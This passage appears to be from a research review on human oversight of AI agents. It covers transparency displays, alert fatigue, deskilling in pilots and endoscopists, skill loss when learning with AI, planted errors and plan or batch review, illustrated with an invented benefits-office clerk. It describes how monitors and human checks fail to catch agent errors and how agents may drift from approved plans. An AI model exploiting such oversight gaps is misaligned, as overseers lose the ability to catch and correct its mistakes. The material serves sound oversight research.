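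Fifty people are enough to establish an effect of 72 points, but too few for most other purposes. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but experience could still make a moderate difference that such a small trial had little chance of detecting. The participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist who had argued about yield measures for a decade might have resisted the agent's influence more. All the participants worked on the same invented dataset, so the size of the effect could be quite different in another task.

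The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants, about a third of the total, had started. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because it makes their results look good. The late registration matters little for the main result, because participants were assigned at random and few analytical choices could produce a 72-point difference if there were no real effect. It would matter more for a borderline result such as the 17-point difference on the final recommendation, but there the researchers kept to their registered test and reported that the effect was not significant.

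The agent also improved the work in some ways. According to 凤凰网, 6 per cent of the analyses done with it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 per cent of those done without AI, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A manager who saw only those figures would reasonably want every analyst to use the agent. The analysts would have little reason to complain, since their work was faster and better and they felt that much of it was theirs.

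### When the outcome gives no sign

People who hand over a whole task cannot watch their own judgement for signs of influence, so they have to judge by the results. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that this is also difficult. In that pilot, AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them it secretly gave some people a weaker model.

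The weaker agents completed about two fewer deals per person and sold the same items for $3.64 less on average, in a market where the median price was $12. One got $38 for a broken folding bicycle that a stronger agent had sold to the same buyer for $65. But participants rated the two kinds of agent almost identically for fairness, giving the weaker 4.06 and the stronger 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had a weaker agent in one mixed run and a stronger one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker agent's results.

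Preferring the weaker agent's results was not necessarily a mistake, because the two runs produced different bundles of goods and someone may have wanted the snowboard more than the extra money. Everyone also knew they had given up control, since they knew the agents would bargain alone, but they did not notice what they lost by it. The clerk reading her Monday summary has the same difficulty. She knows that she no longer decides the claims, but 96 refusals would look much the same whether four or forty of them were wrong.

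### An hour and several years

Neither the aircraft experiment nor the trial with analysts followed anyone for longer than a session, so neither tests whether people notice a loss of control that builds up over months. If participants in the aircraft experiment had stayed at the third level for a year, their ratings might have recovered as they forgot what it was like to choose a heading, or fallen further as the work came to feel like somebody else's.

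Over time, the influence could become harder for the analysts to see. An analyst who works with the same agent every day may come to prefer yield per hectare out of habit. The agent would then agree with the analyst, so no disagreement would alert anyone. A researcher who compared the analyst's stated preference with the agent's at that stage would find them the same, and could not tell which had learned from the other.

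Researchers could test whether people notice by following analysts from their first week with an agent. Each month, they could randomly reverse the agent's position on a few choices where either option is defensible, then ask the analysts how much each decision was their own. If the reversals changed more of the analysts' decisions from month to month while their answers stayed the same, the analysts would be losing control without noticing.

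## Does showing people more keep them aware?

People who do not notice that a machine is steering a decision might notice if it showed them more information. Norman expected better feedback to keep operators informed even when automation did most of the work, and many AI agents now provide a log of their steps and reasoning for a similar purpose. In experiments, extra information has helped people judge an automated system's proposals, but it has also made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

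### Four kinds of display

If the benefits clerk asks an AI agent to process thirty claims by five o'clock, her screen could show four different things while the agent works on the bus driver's claim.

| What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's present state | Reading the tax register for claim 12 of 30 |
| What it will do next | Send a refusal letter at 17:00 |
| Why | April income is above the limit |
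| How uncertain it is | 70 per cent sure that the April total is one month's pay |

A progress message shows the clerk that the agent has not crashed, but the message would look the same if the agent were misreading the register. Knowing when the letter goes out gives her a deadline for stopping it. She can compare the agent's reason with what she knows about the claimant, but here the reason is true and does not reveal the late wages. The agent's stated uncertainty would direct her to the mistake, but the agent can report it only if it has considered that wages may arrive late; otherwise it would probably show 99 per cent confidence.

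The best-known model of such displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information a system can show by Endsley's three levels of awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, which the operator has to perceive. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered, which help the operator understand those actions. Level 3 adds the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty, which help the operator anticipate what comes next. A planned action, such as the refusal letter, therefore belongs to level 1, while a predicted consequence, such as the bus driver falling behind with his rent, belongs to level 3.

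Unlike Endsley's levels of awareness, the levels of transparency do not have to build on one another. Someone short of time may need to see only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because seeing more of an unreliable system should make people trust it less. A good display helps people both accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones, so a manager cannot tell whether it works by counting only the clerk's approvals. Chen and colleagues also warned that every addition gives the operator more to read. They suggested having the computer do complicated calculations and combining information in simple graphics.

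### Choosing between plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested three levels of transparency on people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Each participant completed eight missions at each level, and for every mission an agent recommended a preferred plan and a second choice. In three of the eight, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so someone who always chose the preferred plan would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

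As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research found that both did.

These conditions made transparency unusually likely to help. The agent was wrong so often that participants had a good reason to read what it showed them, and they could check its plan against information about the mission. By contrast, the clerk's software may err in only two claims out of a hundred, and she no longer sees the payslips she would need to catch those errors.

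A later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), found that the benefits depend on the person's job. It covered 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military, selected from 1,714 search results.

| The person's job | Experiments | What more transparency did |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | People judged proposals better in three experiments and no better in one; no extra workload; mixed response times |
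| Supervise the system and step in | 5 | Moderate gains in awareness and performance, with exceptions |
| Only watch | 6 | Unclear; hardly any experiment measured performance |

The clearest benefit was therefore that people judged proposals better, which is not the same as staying aware. Only one of the six experiments on proposals measured situation awareness. In that experiment, awareness improved on tests of what participants knew, but not in participants' own ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

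Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and some had very few participants. The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because the experiments reported their statistics too differently. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi did attempt a meta-analysis of ten experiments, but could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Displays could still help in one job and hurt in another, since those effects would partly cancel out in the average.

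Skraaning and Jamieson found such a contrast in three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, the displays showed what automatic controllers and safety devices were doing, next to the parts of the plant they controlled. The crews responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, they also rated their awareness higher when the system announced which equipment had failed and why. Announcing only what the automation was doing did not raise their ratings.

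In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed its current step, its alerts and its past activity. The crews' awareness did not improve, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less. Van de Merwe and colleagues think the crews may have lacked the capacity to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. An AI agent with a running log in its own window is closer to this arrangement than to the first two, since the clerk can't read the payslips while she is reading the log.

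### Announcing the next action

A log of past actions may come too late to be useful, whereas announcing an action beforehand gives the overseer time to object. The crew at Bangalore might have questioned a message saying the engines were about to go to idle. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested such messages in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task (*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, 2018). When the system announced what it was about to do, people performed better and were more willing to accept its behaviour. The messages also strengthened their sense of control, according to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022).

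The better performance is good evidence for announcing actions in advance. The greater acceptance is harder to judge, because accepting a system's action helps only when the action is right.

Showing uncertainty can also change how much people feel in control. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, had people avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow. In half of the trials, the computer made the choice and the participant had to follow it. The computer also showed its confidence in half of the trials. They measured the sense of control with intentional binding, which may reflect perceived causation instead.

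Among the 34 people in the analysis, the measured sense of control was stronger when the computer showed its confidence. This sense of control varied with the computer's reliability only when people could see that confidence. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), which reports an earlier experiment with a similar method, also linked extra information about the computer's decisions to a stronger sense of control, and to better performance.

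So people may use a confidence score to adjust how responsible they feel for a result, but the score gave them no more power in the trials where they had to follow the computer. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a more worrying pattern, in which people felt more in control of a movement task when the computer ignored some of their mistaken commands. They performed better and took credit for it, even when they knew about the assistance. If the benefits software silently corrected the clerk's mistakes, she might feel more in charge of the letters while having less say in them.

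### From explanations to agents

Research on AI advice has focused on the third kind of display, explanations of why a system recommends something. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Two years later, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance if they made the advice easier to check. Their participants looked for the way out of a maze with an AI's help. People have a reason to check the suggested route when checking it is easier than solving the maze themselves.

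Both teams studied advice on single, short tasks, but someone overseeing an agent may have to check dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. The existing display was a long list of steps with summaries in between, and people using it missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers tried three alternatives, then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the bus driver's case, such a list might include the assumption that he earned in April everything he received that month.

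People found errors faster with the new interface, so it made checking easier, as Vasconcelos's work recommends. But they were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident, which resembles Bansal's result. One difficulty was that users had their own ideas of what counted as a correct answer and changed them as they worked.

Faster checking still has some value. If the clerk could check 60 files a day instead of 48 and was equally accurate on each, she would catch a quarter more errors. But if the interface also made her more confident, she might decide that 40 was enough.

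*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined what people do when an agent's mistake is hard to see. In the main study, 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct results, visible failures or silent defects, which are faults with no obvious sign. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misinterpreted it.

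Better displays might help people who lack evidence, for example by running a revealing test for them. They would help less when people have the evidence but misread it, as some of Manzey's students did.

Both agent studies found that people can feel they have checked an agent's work well when they have not. Neither supports the idea that overseers will catch errors if they can see every step.

### When reading is worth the time

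Much of this evidence fits the rule that extra information helps when it can reveal an error and when reading it takes less effort than redoing the work.

Both conditions matter, as some invented figures for the benefits office show. If two claims in a hundred are wrong and each missed error takes up ten hours of the office's time, an unchecked claim takes up 12 minutes on average. The clerk could check each claim by redoing it by hand, reading a list of the dates wages arrived, or reading a well-written explanation of the decision.

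| What the clerk does | Minutes per claim | Share of errors found | Minutes saved per claim | Net gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redoes the claim | 30 | 90% | 10.8 | −19.2 |
| Reads the payment dates | 2 | 50% | 6.0 | +4.0 |
| Reads the explanation | 2 | 10% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Reading the explanation takes a fifteenth of the time needed to redo the claim, but it is still a waste of time. Reading the payment dates is just as quick and is worthwhile because they expose half of the errors.

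However, the more an error matters, the more reason there is to redo the work instead of relying on a quick display that misses half of the errors. If the office counted each wrong refusal as a loss of 100 hours, redoing a claim would save 78 minutes on balance, while reading the dates would save 58.

A display can reveal an error only if it would look different when the system is wrong. Suppose a convincing explanation accompanies 95 per cent of the correct refusals and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. After reading one, the clerk should lower her estimate of the chance of an error only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, though she may feel much more certain. Now suppose that two wage payments in the same month appear in half of the wrong refusals and only 1 per cent of the correct ones. When she sees two payments, the chance of an error rises to about 50 per cent, and she should open the payslips.

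The rule explains several of the earlier results. Mercado's participants could compare the agent's plan with what they knew about the mission, so seeing more of the plan could help them spot a mistake. The nuclear crews in the third experiment had to look away from the plant to read about the agent. The interface that listed an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but apparently did not help them find many more.

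The rule fits results researchers already had, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Experimenters could give people the same display and plant two kinds of error, one that changes what the display shows and one that does not. If the rule is right, the display should help people catch only the first kind, even if it makes them equally confident about both.

### Logs, summaries and alerts

A complete log may contain the evidence of an error, but reading it can take more time than the task justifies. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work and relying on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. It also cites a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details. Spot checks work well for errors that recur, but less well for isolated ones. If an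 agent makes one serious mistake in 400 steps, a person who reads 40 at random has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

Software can instead direct people to the steps that matter. *VibeTrace*, a tool described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), draws an agent's run as an interactive diagram and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier point. One participant had asked an agent to turn a comparison into a web page. He saw three errors marked in red, including a command too long for the computer to run. He realised that the agent had finished its research but had failed to build the page, and that it needed permission to save its files.

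That was a good use of the log, and much quicker than reading all of it. But failed commands are easy to mark in red because they usually produce an error message. A silent defect produces none, so a user who looks only for red marks may assume all is well. The example also comes from a participant's own project and has no comparison group, so it shows how the tool can help but not how often it does.

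A summary written by the agent gives people less to read, but the agent that made the mistake also chooses what to report. If it never considered that wages could arrive late, its summary cannot mention this. The summary "Thirty claims processed, all incomes checked against the tax register" would be true but would not help the bus driver. The position check on the Royal Majesty had a similar weakness.

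The office could reduce this problem by having a separate program write part of the summary. This program could list every claim with two wage payments in a month, or compare the agent's plan with its log and list the steps the agent skipped. The clerk would then have a short summary that did not depend entirely on the agent's account of its own work.

Alerts are the shortest type of display, but their weakness is false alarms. The office handles 400 claims a week, eight of which are wrong. If an alert system marks 90 per cent of the wrong claims and 20 per cent of the correct ones, the clerk gets about 86 alerts a week, seven of which flag actual errors. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 14 hours. If she finds 80 per cent of the errors in the files she checks, as before, she would catch about six.

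Checking them all would be worth her time, since about 8 per cent of the marked claims are wrong and checking is worthwhile when more than roughly 2 per cent are. But after months in which eleven out of twelve alerts were false, she may dismiss each one after a glance, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands after a series of harmless ones. She might then catch one error a week. A stricter alert that marked 60 per cent of the wrong claims and 2 per cent of the correct ones would produce about 13 alerts, five of them real, and she would catch about four errors in just over two hours. The stricter alert is probably better for any clerk except one who never tires of the noisier one.

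### What overseers ask for

In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had psychologists and computer scientists check the marks an AI system had given to student tests, then asked them what would help them do this. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

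They preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and use that knowledge to find points it had awarded wrongly, or to concentrate on borderline answers. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, but this would find more errors only if the AI happened to make its mistakes on those tests.

The participants wanted a clear description of their responsibilities, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, and contact with other overseers. To know the AI's strengths and weaknesses, overseers need a record of the kinds of case it has got wrong before, which none of the four displays provides for a single case. Chen and colleagues had already cited a proposal to show operators a system's past performance. In the benefits office, a clerk who could see that the software had wrongly refused nine of the last twenty claimants with irregular wages would know which files to open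 first.

Overseers also need different information depending on their task. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over from a failed system and detecting errors in its output. An operator who has to take over needs to know what the system is doing and what it was about to do. A clerk looking for wrong refusals needs the reasons for each decision, its uncertainty and, above all, the original evidence.

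The workshops recorded what participants wanted, and their designs were paper sketches, so nobody yet knows whether they would help participants find more errors. Participants also wanted to contribute something meaningful of their own to the marking, which a better display cannot provide if their only job is to check the AI's work.

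## Does taking part keep people able to intervene?

Overseers who do some of the work themselves may stay more capable than those who only read about it. A clerk who still checks payslips has to think about them, stays in practice and gets her own answer to compare with the software's. The case for keeping overseers involved in the work is strongest if people lose skill when a machine does it. Bainbridge warned that unused skills fade, but the experiments comparing degrees of automation were too short to test this.

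### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with automated navigation. In some parts of the test they steered by hand along a programmed route. In others they had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, or cope with faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

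The pilots still steered well. Switching off the autopilot did not significantly increase their errors during the arrival or the approach, although only two of the 16 ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows them how to steer. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks of flying.

| Error without the usual automation | Pilots who made it |
|---|---|
| Did not set the published course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
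| Misjudged by miles where to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 |
| Came close to stalling because of a false speed reading | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. With one exception, the pilots noticed every instrument fault and said so aloud, but they had trouble working out what the fault was. Five pilots did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were correct, and all five left their assigned altitude. An overseer can therefore notice that something is wrong and still be unable to correct it.

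Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight about 20 per cent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they don't. But some pilots may be less careful than others, which would explain both the wandering and the errors.

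Nobody had tested these pilots before they began flying with automation, so the experiment can't measure how much any of them had lost. The pattern does match a 1971 study, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but got worse at remembering procedures and tracking their position. The simulated flights were also harder than real ones in one respect, because the copilot had instructions not to point out problems.

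If Casner and colleagues are right, having pilots steer by hand now and then mostly exercises the skill that needs practice least. Likewise, the benefits clerk would remember how to enter a wage figure long after she had stopped questioning unusually high ones.

### Doctors on days without AI

Medicine allows a more direct test because some hospitals switch their AI on and off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

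In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent. If lost skill caused the whole fall, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients, the doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

Other changes at the time may have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference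 between the two periods.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is more than they found without AI in the same months but no more than they had found before the AI arrived. This adds to the doubt about whether lost skill explains the lower rate without AI, because something else, such as the longer lists, could have lowered both rates after the AI arrived.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres.

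| Patients with a polyp found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors seemed to do better, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The trial is good evidence against a large lasting loss but weaker evidence against a modest one, since its results are compatible with a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors.

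*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study, also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of searching more than an ability to recognise adenomas. That would be reassuring for a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but less so for one that uses it every day and needs its doctors to notice what it misses.

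### Learning a tool with AI's help

People who use AI while learning a skill may fail to acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half the programmers completed two programming tasks with an AI assistant, and the other half completed them without one. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

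The programmers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when overseeing AI-written code. The AI group learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner, and the time difference was not statistically significant.

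Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), programmers who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been the keenest learners. The groups were also small, since only about 26 people had the assistant.

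The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured what people learned in one sitting, not what they would know after a year on the job. The result is still a concern for employers, because two new programmers can hand in equally good work when only one of them could repair it, and a manager who looks only at the work can't tell which one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If seeing an answer stops people from thinking, a designer can hold it back at first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to swap an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait before the advice appeared, or click a button to see it.

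Designs that made people do something before seeing a system's advice reduced how often they followed the advice when it was wrong. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, so the overseers who most need this help may benefit least from it.

Because users dislike such designs, a software company whose sales depend on user satisfaction has a reason not to offer them. The employer would have to ask for them and then accept slower work. The benefits clerk does not have time to judge all of the day's 80 claims before seeing the software's answers. Doing so for every fifth claim, at ten minutes each, would take two hours and 40 minutes a day.

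Answering before seeing the machine's answer gives people's judgement only limited protection from its influence. Many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial switched sides after stating a view. The protection also depends on the information people have when they decide. The clerk needs the bus driver's payslips as well as time to think. If she sees only his April total, she will refuse him on her own, and the software's refusal will then look like confirmation.

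Newer experiments have looked at the effect on learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles unaided, then with AI available on request, then unaided again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, which suggests that even a small obstacle changes behaviour. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, but this result is harder to interpret because people who found the puzzles difficult would have asked for more help anyway.

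*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials of this sort. In one, an AI tutor raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their scores by 17 per cent in a later exam without AI. But people improved when they practised a task themselves and the AI commented on their attempts. The order of work may matter more than the amount of help. This is a reason to have the clerk decide first and the software review her decision, rather than the reverse.

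All these experiments measured results over a session or a course. None followed overseers long enough to see whether they start typing a quick first answer just to reach the advice, as people who answer the same prompt 80 times a day might.

### A say before the software gets more authority

Managers can also involve people before extending what the software may do. At the benefits office, the clerk could have tested step four on past claims and told the manager whether it was safe to drop the confirmation. This addresses two losses, since she would learn what the software gets wrong and could object while her objection could still change the decision.

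There is little evidence that taking part keeps people able to intervene. Researchers do not seem to have compared offices that consulted their overseers before each step in automation with offices that did not. In Robodebt, Taylor's internal warning did not stop the scheme, so consultation would need to place some obligation on the manager, such as having to answer objections in writing before going ahead.

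A trial run also has to be large enough to be informative. If the clerk thoroughly checks 50 of the software's past decisions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as six per cent. To be reasonably sure that it was below one per cent, she would need about 300 files without a mistake, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. The office would have to pay for those hours before the software had saved it any money. If the clerk fears for her job, she also has a motive to find fault with the software.

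### Sharing the task

Another way to keep people involved is to split a job between the person and the computer. Kaber and Endsley tested ten such divisions in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to catch them all, so the job included forming a strategy and choosing a box as well as eliminating it. In some of the ten-minute trials the computer failed three times, and the students had to work by hand for a minute.

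Three of the divisions show how the results varied.

| Who did what | Boxes dealt with | Understanding of the situation | Recovery after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student chose each box; computer helped to eliminate it | More | Poorer | Better |
| Student lined up several boxes; computer eliminated them | More | Poorer | Worse |
| Both suggested strategies; computer chose and acted | Fewer | Better | Worse |

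People recovered better when they still carried out part of the action themselves. Kaber and Endsley think that students who lined up boxes in advance missed what was happening because they were concentrating on what would come next.

The column on understanding shows that students understood the situation best when they did not have to choose strategies alone, even under full automation, probably because they had more time to look around. This seems to count against the idea that participation keeps people aware. If the part people keep is demanding enough, participation can apparently leave them better able to take over but worse informed about what they are taking over.

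In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 pilots fly a simulator while they watched lights and gauges and attacked ground targets. The computer either handled the targets completely or found and identified them but left the final decision to fire to the pilot. Pilots reacted faster to the lights and gauges when they made that decision, although it gave them slightly more to do.

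Under full automation, participants still had to watch the computer's attacks and report afterwards how many had succeeded. Supervisors who remain responsible for automated work usually have to do something similar, so the comparison applies to most workplaces. It would not apply to tasks that people can safely ignore.

Both experiments lasted minutes and concerned awareness and speed of recovery, so they provide no evidence about skill. Sharing a task also means the organisation saves less labour than it hoped for as long as the arrangement lasts. At the benefits office, the clerk might keep calculating income from the payslips and let the software do everything after that. This would protect the bus driver, but the calculation is probably the work the manager most wanted to automate.

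### Going back to manual work for a while

A less demanding option is to return people to manual work temporarily. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in three half-hour sessions on a flight simulation similar to the one in the earlier complacency experiments. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at catching the automatic routine's failures. Some participants then had to watch the gauges without the routine for ten minutes before getting it back. They caught significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes.

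Giving the ten minutes of manual work only to people who had been monitoring badly had about the same effect as giving it to everyone. An organisation could therefore save money by giving the manual period only to those who need it, if it can identify them.

Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a skill, so the manual period probably improved attention. It may have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or broken the monotony. Nobody measured whether the benefit lasted until the next day. Hancock also warns that people perform worse around each handover between person and automation. An airline would therefore have to schedule manual flying for a quiet part of the flight.

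People need to do the manual work regularly to keep their skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They do not regard every loss of practice as harmful. A doctor who no longer has to search each frame might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel, and the hospital needs to preserve only the abilities that matter when the AI is absent or wrong.

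Practising without the AI may harm patients. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred when the AI was on. If that difference came from the AI, 1,000 practice examinations would leave adenomas undetected in about 29 more patients than the same number of examinations with the AI. In the Norwegian trial, the AI made no clear difference to experienced doctors, so practising without it would do their patients little harm. Simulators avoid the problem, but the hospital has to buy them and give doctors time away from patients.

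The same question arises at the benefits office, where processing claims by hand only takes time. If the clerk does this for three hours every Friday morning, at half an hour per claim, she completes six. With two errors in every hundred claims, she would catch a mistake about once every two months. The purpose of these mornings is to keep her able to do the work, but a manager who judged them by the number of mistakes she caught would cancel them.

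### Planted errors

To keep screeners looking, airports use software that projects an image of a gun or a bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was a test. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the tests give screeners more to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

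*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends the same method for AI agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's work, and an overseer who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. The paper also warns that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them. Overseers who know that their scores count may learn to spot only the planted errors.

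Suppose the benefits office adds 12 faulty claims a week to the 400 real ones, eight of which are wrong. The clerk now meets 20 errors a week instead of eight. The office also learns how good she is at catching them, which it could not learn from the real errors because nobody knows about the ones she misses. A precise estimate takes time, though. If she catches eight of the first 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 20 to 60 per cent.

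Planted errors work by making mistakes seem more common than they are. That is justified when a missed mistake does great harm, as in an airport. But if mistakes are so rare and minor that the clerk would be right to check less, planting errors makes her waste time on unnecessary checks.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An office that plants only claims with missing signatures will keep its clerk alert to missing signatures, but not necessarily to other errors. Someone has to invent plausible cases, keep them secret and make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real person. Even in airports, it is difficult to establish whether planting threats improves the detection of real ones, because bombs in luggage are so rare.

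### Reviewing plans and batches

Planted errors keep people alert when they make many small decisions. Another option is to ask people for fewer decisions that are worth more thought. If an agent asks a clerk for permission five times on each of 30 claims, she faces 150 requests and is unlikely to look carefully at each. She could instead approve the agent's plan at the start and review all 30 draft letters together at the end.

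A plan lets the user correct the method for all claims at once. If the plan is to "compare April income with the limit", she can ask what happens when an employer reports wages late. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw, which suggests that people engage with them. But a plan can't show what the agent will find in the registers, and the agent may not follow the plan.

Reviewing requests in a batch reveals patterns that are hard to see one request at a time. Three refused claimants whose income doubled in April would stand out in a list of 30 letters, but the clerk might approve each letter without question if they came an hour apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests showing such a batch as a list of changes, with automatic checks for anything that does not need judgement. For consequential actions, it also proposes that the agent stop and offer several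 options, or that an on-screen prompt have reviewers state what evidence would change their mind.

Batch review works only while the actions are still drafts. If the agent has already posted the letters, the clerk can read what it sent but can't stop it. Advance planning may also slow people's response to problems. In Kaber and Endsley's study, students who lined up work in advance recovered more slowly when the computer failed. Similarly, a clerk who has approved a plan may turn to her next job and be slow to notice that the agent has stopped following it.

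Both kinds of review address approval fatigue, and they place little burden on users because they replace many interruptions with a few. Developers would have to build them, and have a commercial reason to do so because users dislike interruptions. The effect of these reviews on errors is largely untested. Researchers could test it by planting the same dangerous action in single requests, plans and batches, and counting how often people stop it in each.

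### Remedies for each of the five steps

The benefits office would need different measures as its software took over more of the work.

| Step | Measure | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software fetches the facts | She asks for the payslips in one claim in 20, chosen at random | About 3 hours a week |
| 2. Software ranks the options | She decides those claims from the payslips before she sees the ranking | No more than in step one |
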